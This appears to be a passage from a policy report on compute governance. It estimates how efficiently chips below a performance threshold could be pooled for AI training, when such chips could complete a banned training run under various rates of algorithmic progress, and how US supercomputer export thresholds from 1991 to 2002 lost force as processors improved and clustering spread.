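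*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites an earlier test with a smaller loss of throughput. Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on old T4 data-center GPUs, and throughput was about 20% lower than in centralized training. But these GPUs had connections of 500 megabytes per second, several times faster than the median in the Pluralis run.

Even if the chips at every site stay busy, training across distant sites may improve a model less per calculation. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but 80.6% against 84.3% on a test of common-sense sentence completion. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models used different data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it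 in 2026 is weak evidence that distance does not make training less efficient.

For a cleaner comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster for 27,000 steps, a little under half of the full run. This reference model's training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B. But it used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from the compression itself. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, performed comparably to one trained centrally.

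These results may not hold at a much larger scale. Pluralis chose not to add machines to the slowest section of its model, because the extra copies could have drifted apart and slowed learning more than the added speed helped. Lidin and colleagues also note that sites which exchange results less often produce a worse model. An organizer who adds sites, or lets them work alone for longer to save bandwidth, will eventually get a worse model.

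How much this matters depends on the size of the run an agreement forbids. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, again counting six operations per parameter per token. This is nearly half of the lowest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, so existing methods are already close to it. The assumed run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about a thousand times larger than Covenant-72B and 16,000 times larger than Pluralis-8B, so any efficiency figure for distant sites at that scale is an extrapolation.

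### Reinforcement learning and inference

Pre-training requires constant data exchange among all the chips working on a model, while inference can be split among separate groups of chips that answer different questions independently. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. DeepSeek uses larger groups to serve many users efficiently. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the company processes users' questions on groups of 32 H800s and generates the answers on groups of 144.

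Link speed still matters inside each group. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that the theoretical limit for a model like V3 is 67 tokens per second for a user over links of 50 gigabytes per second, and about 1,200 over links of 900 gigabytes per second. Very little data has to move between groups. Scher and Thiergart point out that a connection can be fast enough to carry the text a model produces but far too slow for the corrections that chips exchange in training.

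Reinforcement learning falls between pre-training and inference in how easily it can be split among separate groups of chips. The model has to generate large numbers of attempts, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* identifies the speed of this generation as a critical bottleneck. Separate groups can generate the attempts and send back text, but the chips that update the model must still communicate intensively, and every group needs a fresh copy of the model after an update. Barnett puts the largest open models at around a terabyte, which would take more than three hours to download at the median speed of a Pluralis contributor but only seconds over data-center links.

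Pooling losses therefore protect a limit on pre-training better than a limit on reinforcement learning or inference. As developers use a larger share of their compute to generate attempts, the average loss from pooling will shrink, even if the hardware and links stay the same.

### Do the losses protect a threshold?

As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes, export controls are based on the assumption that restricted parties cannot combine weaker chips into equivalent compute, but the controls do nothing to prevent this.

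The assumption probably offers some protection. Avraham and colleagues argue that with standard software, training over home connections would be impractically slow, and the run would stop whenever a participant left. Pluralis-8B took years of research on compression and fault tolerance, and it is still a small model by current standards. Nobody has publicly shown that such methods work for a frontier-sized run, so an organizer would have to risk a lot of money and time to find out.

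Scher and Thiergart doubt that this is enough. Large training runs now take place in a few big data centers because that is most efficient, but a ban would change the incentives. They think a state with ample resources could carry out a large run by combining several holdings of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Barnett also considers distributed training one of the main ways a compute limit could fail. Recent modelling finds that pooling chips would be expensive but affordable for states.

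At 50% efficiency, a training run needs twice as many chips and roughly twice as much electricity. This could put the run out of reach for a company or a group of volunteers, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could pay for it. For gaming cards, scattered ownership is a much stronger barrier than lost efficiency. If only a small share of the cards can be gathered, the usable stock can shrink a hundredfold or more. Weak data-center chips don't have this barrier if a few companies in one country own them.

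### A range for pooling efficiency

A defensible estimate is that one pre-training run could use 30% to 75% of the excluded stock, with 50% as the central figure. The upper end reflects Huawei's results in purpose-built clusters, where weaker chips did about a quarter less work than expected. Spreading such chips over several well-equipped sites would lose roughly another 5% to 20%, if the idle times in recent runs are typical.

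The lower end is half the 63% that Pluralis measured, and the halving is a guess at the effect of a far larger run. The true figure could be well below 30% for gaming cards on home connections, since no published run is large enough to tell. It could exceed 75% for H20-like chips in one cluster, because DeepSeek lost almost nothing to links much slower than the H20's.

At 50% efficiency, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 80,000 H100-equivalents of excluded chips for a year instead of 40,000. At 75% it needs about 53,000, and at 30% about 133,000. Efficiency is likely to rise over time, since Huawei's utilization went from 18.9% to 30.0% within one project and a threshold on chip performance doesn't limit software improvements. Someone setting a threshold to last for years should therefore plan for the upper end of the efficiency range.

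## When the excluded stock catches up

Excluded chips catch up with a training run once the chips that one actor can gather and pool would finish it in the time available. The crossover date is the first date at which

surviving stock × gatherable share × pooling efficiency × yearly FLOP per H100-equivalent × run length in years ≥ compute needed

One H100-equivalent performs 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year, as before. This calculation assumes a one-year training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes longer runs as unlikely under current conditions, although an actor with no faster option might accept one.

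The right-hand side depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. It is constant if the agreement bans training runs above a certain size. It falls over time if the aim is to keep a certain ability out of reach, because developers learn to train equally able models with less compute. It rises if the excluded chips have to match the largest runs of unrestrained developers. One can also compare the excluded stock with all the world's covered chips.

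The calculations below use the earlier example, where makers ship one million excluded chips a year, each a quarter as fast as an H100, and a fifth of the stock retires each year. The stock starts at zero and levels off at 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Pooling efficiency is set at 0.3, the bottom of the estimated range, so the calculated dates fall toward the late end.

### A run of fixed size

The target is again 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Reaching that target in a year would take about 133,000 H100-equivalents of excluded chips at a pooling efficiency of 0.3.

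If one actor holds every excluded chip, the stock is large enough after about seven months. The actor could start the run then and finish it a year later. If the actor can gather only 10% of the chips, the total stock has to reach 1.33 million H100-equivalents. The stock levels off at 1.25 million, so the actor never has enough chips for the run.

That "never" becomes about 11 years if the gatherable share is 12% instead of 10%. In the example, a run of this size eventually becomes possible if the usable share (gatherable share times pooling efficiency) exceeds 3.2%, and the assumptions above put it at 3%. Nobody can estimate either factor that precisely, so a regulator should not rely on a result this close to 3.2%.

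The stock keeps growing after the crossover date, which shortens the run and leaves inspectors less time to notice and stop it. An actor with the whole stock would need twelve months for the run if it started at the crossover date, seven months if it started one year later, four months if two years later, and two months if five years later.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the less time it needs to reach the frontier at which development paused. In the paper's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating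 then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile for about 32 months.

These numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which compute doubles every six months. The excluded stock in the example grows much more slowly after its first years, but excluded chips can also cause an agreement to fail by making a violation too quick for others to respond to, even if no violation has happened yet.

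### An ability of fixed level

Suppose the agreement is meant to keep a certain ability out of reach, and that training a model with that ability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls threefold each year, it will be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two. An actor with 10% of the stock, who could never complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, could train a model with this ability after about 1.4 years.

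The table changes one assumption at a time. It gives the years until the stock suffices.

| Changed assumption | Fixed run | Need falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% gatherable, 0.3 pooling efficiency) | never | 1.4 |
| Gatherable share of 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gatherable share of 1% | never | 2.9 |
| Pooling efficiency of 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Pooling efficiency of 0.75 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
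| 2 million chips a year | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 500,000 chips a year | never | 1.8 |
| Average chip life of 3 years | never | 1.4 |
| Average chip life of 9 years | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Shipments growing 10% a year | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Initial need of 10^25 FLOP | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Initial need of 10^27 FLOP | never | 1.8 |

Shipments, chip speed, gatherable share, pooling efficiency and run length all multiply together, so doubling any one has the same effect as doubling any other. The inputs with the widest plausible range therefore matter most. For a fixed run, these are the gatherable share, which can differ a hundredfold or more between data-center chips and gaming cards, and the run limit, which differs a thousandfold across draft agreements. Pooling efficiency varies by a factor of only 2.5 across its estimated range. Chip lifetimes matter mainly when the stock is close to leveling off.

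When the computing power needed falls every year, the rate of that fall affects the catch-up date more than any hardware input does. Cutting the share of the stock that can be gathered from 10% to 1% delays the date by only a year and a half. If the need falls threefold a year, it shrinks tenfold in 2.1 years, so making the usable stock ten times smaller delays the date by at most 2.1 years. If the need falls sixtyfold a year, the delay is less than seven months.

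Real stocks do not start at zero. The Chinese H20 order of 2025, at about 190,000 H100-equivalents, would have been enough for the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the day it arrived. The stock of gaming cards, which eventually reaches 12 to 23 million H100-equivalents, would be enough if an organizer gathered 0.6% to 1.1% of it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, one card in several thousand would be enough. However, a pooling efficiency of 0.3 may be too high for gaming cards.

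### How fast the compute need falls

According to Barnett, published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They are based on different methods and partly measure different things.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It starts from a formula, called a scaling law, for the error a language model makes when it predicts text:

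error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. The study assumes that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, and that both bonuses grow exponentially with time. A developer can then reach the same error with fewer real parameters and less real data, and so with less compute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that developers could match earlier performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, which most writers round to three.

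Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with test results instead of prediction error. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability scale and assumed that

ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained models of several sizes in the same way. These estimates average 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

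The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but find no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). For each of a dozen levels on an index of test scores, Scher took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. Slopes ranged widely, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, because some lines rest on only a few models. The median was 16, and an average with subjective weights was 57. Overall, Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

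One commenter objected that the high numbers came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. But the commenter still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The commenter's own forecast for one score level still implied a 13-fold fall in a year, and Scher and the commenter agreed that threefold was too low.

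The estimates differ for several reasons:

- The threefold figure covers only pre-training. The higher ones partly include post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, where progress has recently been rapid.
- The threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023, while Scher's covers 2023 to 2025.
- Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others reproduce an ability once somebody has reached it. They can train on the first model's answers, a shortcut called distillation, and they know that the goal is achievable.
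- Developers often don't publish their training compute, so every estimate rests on few data points and strong assumptions.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the threefold and the sixfold estimate, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The earlier study assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. According to one critic, dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is nonetheless about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also says "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

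*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources for a lower estimate of 3 to 4 times a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is an executive's guess and another is based on the prices of using models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6. Prices for a fixed ability have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year, but those declines also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, so they are a poor guide to how much compute training needs.

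The right rate for excluded chips depends on whether anyone has already trained a model with the ability in question. If someone has, and the model's answers or parameters are available, the catch-up rate applies. If the agreement stopped development before anyone reached that ability, developers have no model to learn from, so a lower rate is more realistic.

The next table shows how many years pass before the example's stock is enough, at different rates and gatherable shares. The initial need is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and pooling efficiency is 0.3.

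| Yearly fall in compute need | 10% gatherable | 1% gatherable | 0.1% gatherable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | never | never |
| 1.2-fold | 3.8 | 13 | 26 |
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At any growth rate of threefold or more, the stock is large enough within five years even if an actor can gather only one chip in a thousand. Scattered ownership, the best protection against the use of gaming cards, therefore delays that use by a few years at most if progress continues at the measured rates.

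If the compute needed for training kept falling, one chip would eventually be enough. Each chip in the example delivers about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The compute needed would reach that level after about 11 years if it fell threefold a year, 5 years if it fell tenfold and 3 years if it fell sixtyfold. Barnett says governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at that point. This is a long extrapolation, and a model that needed little compute to train might still not fit in one chip's memory.

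### Would progress slow if large experiments were banned?

All these rates come from a period when developers could run experiments of any size they could afford. An agreement that banned large training runs would ban large experiments too, and progress might then slow so much that the table's lower rows no longer apply.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with older and newer methods and found that some improvements help far more in large runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total saving exceeds a factor of 20,000. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of all measured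 gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

On this account, much of the measured progress came from applying a few inventions in ever larger training runs. If runs stopped growing, that source of progress would end. It would be especially weak for a fixed level of ability, because the runs needed to reach it get smaller every year, and these inventions save less in smaller runs.

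But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 FLOP extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in data. Ho thinks data probably explains recent gains better, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data does not obviously require large experiments.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested the objection more directly. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s per research project, or under a limit on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2 (2019). Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing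 the same calculation.

These numbers leave out failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps at a larger scale. They also count every improvement equally, although some matter far more than others. The operations used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks limits at that level may slow progress.

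The transformer shows how the two studies fit together. Its inventors used eight processors that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. No proposed agreement would have prevented that work. Most of the benefit came later, when developers trained much larger models with the new design. A ban on large runs would therefore delay the benefits of inventions more than it would prevent the inventions themselves.

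Excluded chips would also supply the hardware for research. In the example, makers ship a million of these chips each year, and four match one H100 in nominal speed, so 32 would match eight H100s and 4,000 would match 1,000. Without separate limits on research, a laboratory could keep testing most ideas on hardware that nobody monitors. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress, since some improvements help at any level of compute.

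The objection is probably right that a lasting ban would slow progress. A rate of 10 or 60 times a year looks unlikely under such a ban, and twofold or less is plausible. The slowdown would matter a great deal if the chips are widely scattered. At a gatherable share of 1%, slowing progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year moves the catch-up date from about 3 years away to about 13. The slowdown matters less if the chips are in a few hands. At a share of 10%, the excluded stock would never catch up without progress, but it would in about five years with progress of just 1.1-fold a year, which is far below any central estimate. For the threshold to hold, progress must stop almost completely or the gatherable share must be very small.

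### A frontier that keeps growing

If no agreement limits training runs on covered chips, excluded chips look much weaker beside the largest of those runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate tracks the five largest models at any time, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The growth comes from using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

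If the frontier run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after one year and 1.6 × 10^30 after five. Even if one actor holds all of the example's stock, it could supply at most 40% of the frontier run, after about seven months. That share falls to 34% after one year, 3% after three and 0.2% after five.

An existing stock changes the early years but not the outcome. If the stock began at 2 million H100-equivalents, someone who owned all of it could at first do a run 15 times as large as the frontier run, but the frontier would overtake the stock after about 1.6 years.

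Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, more than the example's whole stock, which never passes 1.25 million. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, because the supply of chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this growth is slowing further, though it isn't statistically significant. A one-year run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. If both growth rates held, that share would double every year and reach 100% after nine years.

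Other limits would take effect earlier. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a full year around 2029. Without that lengthening, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading companies have been taking a rising share of the world's chips and can keep doing so for only a few more years. But the excluded stock would still fall behind a slower frontier. If the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would peak at 68% of the frontier run after about a year and then decline.

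Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how excluded chips can reach a fixed level of AI ability while falling further behind the frontier. Better hardware and methods have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Those with the largest budgets benefit too, so they keep their lead and usually reach new abilities first.

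In the example, the access effect determines when the excluded stock is large enough to reach a fixed level of ability, but it doesn't affect how the stock compares with the frontier. If both sides use the same methods, a threefold improvement triples the value of everyone's compute, so the ratio between the excluded stock and the frontier run stays the same. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can even extend their lead, because they raise their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret.

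A regulator who monitors only covered chips can use that lead. Dangerous abilities would normally appear first in models from monitored clusters, and the regulator can work out from the crossover date how long it will be before someone could reproduce them on excluded chips. In the example with a 10% share and a threefold fall, that is 1.4 years. Pilz and colleagues suggest using such a period to build defenses, for example by having the stronger models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defense that this doesn't work.

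Pilz and colleagues observe that where performance has a ceiling, leaders gain little from further improvements and smaller actors catch up. An agreement that stops large runs has much the same effect on everyone who obeys it, and so removes their lead. Progress on the covered clusters stops, while the access effect continues for owners of excluded chips. The stricter the agreement is toward covered chips, the more it depends on keeping the excluded stock small or hard to gather.

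### The total capacity of covered chips

The last comparison is between all excluded and all covered chips. It shows how much of the world's computing power an inspector would miss, but not whether a particular run is possible. Whether anyone could gather the chips is irrelevant here, because both totals are spread across many owners.

According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was over 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2025 at about 20 million. A few of the chips in this total would fall below a threshold of 4,800 TPP, but treating all 20 million H100-equivalents as covered makes little difference.

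The excluded stock never comes close to covered capacity as long as covered capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. After one year, covered chips would total 50 million H100-equivalents, 40 times the level at which the excluded stock in the example stops growing. Even if falling prices doubled excluded shipments every two and a half years, as in the earlier calculation, those shipments would grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

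An agreement could also freeze covered capacity. If owners may replace chips that fail, the total stays at 20 million. The example's stock of gaming cards never reaches that total, but it would in about 33 years if shipments grew 10% a year, or in about 13 if they doubled every two and a half years. At a pooling efficiency of 0.3, the example's eventual stock would equal only 18% to 35% of the covered total.

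If the agreement also bans replacements, covered capacity shrinks. If 20% of it retires each year, the example's excluded stock catches up after about 14 years, when both stand at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If covered capacity starts at 15 million instead of 20 million, this happens just over a year earlier. If excluded chips are counted at 30% of their nominal speed, it takes 20 years.

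These dates assume that a freeze leaves excluded shipments unchanged, which is doubtful. Factories that could no longer sell covered chips would have spare capacity, and customers would still want computing power. At 2.5-fold growth, the industry added about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If makers moved a tenth of that output to chips just below the threshold, the excluded stock would grow by 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 250,000, and would equal the shrinking covered stock after about seven years.

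## How supercomputer export thresholds aged

The United States has tried fixed performance limits on exported supercomputers before. From 1991 it used a performance level to decide which computers needed special controls when sold to countries such as China and Russia, and by 2002 it had raised that level almost a thousandfold. The limits applied to whole machines, and officials were worried about weapons design and code-breaking rather than AI. But ordinary products kept getting faster and buyers learned to combine them, as would happen under an agreement on chips.

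### From a list of machines to a score

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, describes how the controls began. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical, because many manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first models. A year earlier, the United States and Japan had agreed to control the fastest machines by name, about ten models in all.

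In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a score that starts from a processor's peak speed and adjusts it for the length of the numbers:

adjusted speed = operations per second × (1/3 + bit length/96)

A machine's CTP combines the speeds of its processors, adjusted for the length of the numbers they work on. A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half. TPP gives less weight to short numbers, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.

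In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

APP = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second) over all processors

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the specialized type used in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The first APP limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. APP is a poor measure of an AI chip's performance because it ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which make up most of the computation in AI training.

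### A thousandfold rise in ten years

The first two limits in the table come from Goodman and colleagues. The rest come from two reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress. *Export Controls* (2000) covers the limits from 1996 to 2000, and *Export Controls* (2002) covers the last two.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
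| February 1994 | 1,500 | definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 | civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | all buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | all buyers in those countries |

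From 1991 to 2002 the limit grew by about 92% a year, doubling every 13 months. Ordinary processors improved more slowly. Goodman and colleagues put the clock rates of these processors at 20 megahertz around 1989 and 200 to 300 megahertz in 1995, or roughly 50% growth a year. At that rate, the 1991 limit of 195 MTOPS would have reached about 14,000 by 2002 instead of 190,000. Clock rates understate the improvement because newer processors also did more per clock cycle, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

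Much of the rest came from putting more processors into each machine. The government justified the August 2000 limit by citing an upcoming computer with eight processors and 26,000 MTOPS, and the January 2002 limit by citing one with 32 processors and nearly 190,000 MTOPS. The second computer had four times as many processors, but each was only about 80% faster. A limit on single chips avoids this problem only while each chip is a single piece of silicon, and makers of AI chips now join several pieces into one GPU.

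The limit also rose in jumps, staying at 195 for more than two and a half years and then rising almost eightfold. Goodman and colleagues blame the government for postponing reviews until industry pressure built up. In 1991, the year the 195 limit took effect, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete.

### A lower and an upper bound

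Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method anyone could repeat. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military tasks need very fast computers, some hostile countries can carry out those tasks, and governments can control those computers. The first condition gives an upper bound for the threshold, and the third gives a lower bound.

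The lower bound is the performance of the best machine that governments cannot control. To judge whether a machine could be controlled, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, age and price, the number sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

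Upgrades were particularly hard to control. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and a version with 18 for $1.2 million. A buyer of such a machine could start with a small version that needed no special license and add processors later without telling anyone. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once enough units had sold and a second-hand market had formed.

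The lower bound also had to account for what restricted countries could build themselves. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, a 64-processor machine that used commercially available chips. India had bought an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the conditions of sale kept its scientists from using it. By 1995 ordinary Western machines were faster than most if not all such projects, so those machines determined the bound. Goodman and colleagues put it at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade.

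The upper bound on the threshold is the performance that important military tasks require, because a higher threshold would let buyers get a suitable machine without a license. Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 computing applications in US defense and asked some of the people who ran them for the least computing power that would still be useful. The question was unusual for engineers who always wanted more, and their answers were partly subjective. For some tasks, the minimum depended on a deadline. Someone who needs to break a code within 24 hours gains little from a computer that takes a week.

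Most of the research applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer stop them. Even designing a basic nuclear weapon was possible on machines whose export nobody could control. But one group of tasks, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed at least around 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed at least around 10,000. A limit between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS was therefore both enforceable and useful in 1995.

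That range would not last, because the lower bound was rising every year and the minimum for a given task tended to fall as programmers found better methods. The authors forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 in 1997, and they recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, and the limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers took effect three months later. A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a task that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

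### Clusters of ordinary computers

Both bounds apply to single machines, but by 1995 researchers were connecting ordinary workstations into clusters. Goodman and colleagues had no doubt that most clusters were uncontrollable, but decided that clusters should not set the lower bound. They considered most clusters uncontrollable because people built them from common computers, standard networks and free software.

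Their reason was the slow connections between the computers. Cluster networks were typically 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine, in both delay and the amount of data they carried. Clusters did well when each computer could work on its own part of a problem, as in ray tracing, which calculates the paths of light through a scene. They did badly at weather prediction, where neighboring regions affect one another at every step. In most of the cases that Goodman and colleagues cite, adding computers helped until a cluster had about 8 to 12, and did little after that.

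But the study also found that clusters or networks were at least adequate for about two thirds of the military research and development programs it examined, so a limit on single machines was already useless for those programs. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered clusters only briefly and asked for a separate study. The CTP rules included no approved way to score a cluster.

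Five years later the problem was much larger. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. The fastest mass-market processor then scored 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty nominally added up to 70,000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

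Livermore estimated that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers, and that commercial clusters reached up to about a third of the performance of the best integrated parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, thought that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Livermore expected this to matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

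GAO's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. Its own report explains that multiplying one computer's score by the number of computers ignores the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Some experts also told GAO that certain military problems couldn't be split up for a cluster. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clustering had made control of fast computers ineffective, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters were not comparable to integrated machines. The record shows that clusters could exceed the limit when their scores were added together and could do work that was easy to divide, but not that they could replace supercomputers for everything else.

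### How the government justified higher limits

A law passed in 1997 required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the threshold. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. The first point corresponds roughly to the lower bound and the other two to the upper bound.

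In practice, the lower bound determined the threshold. The August 2000 report predicted that computers of 26,000 MTOPS would soon be widely available and set the limit slightly above them, at 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the report discussed only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers up to that level. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was about to open to civilian buyers.

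Nobody had worked out how much the increases would harm national security. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* had already found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries might use fast computers or what performance they would need. The Defense Department based its claims about military risk on the 1998 study by Goodman and colleagues, but they said they had asked the government which countries could make use of such computers and had received few answers.

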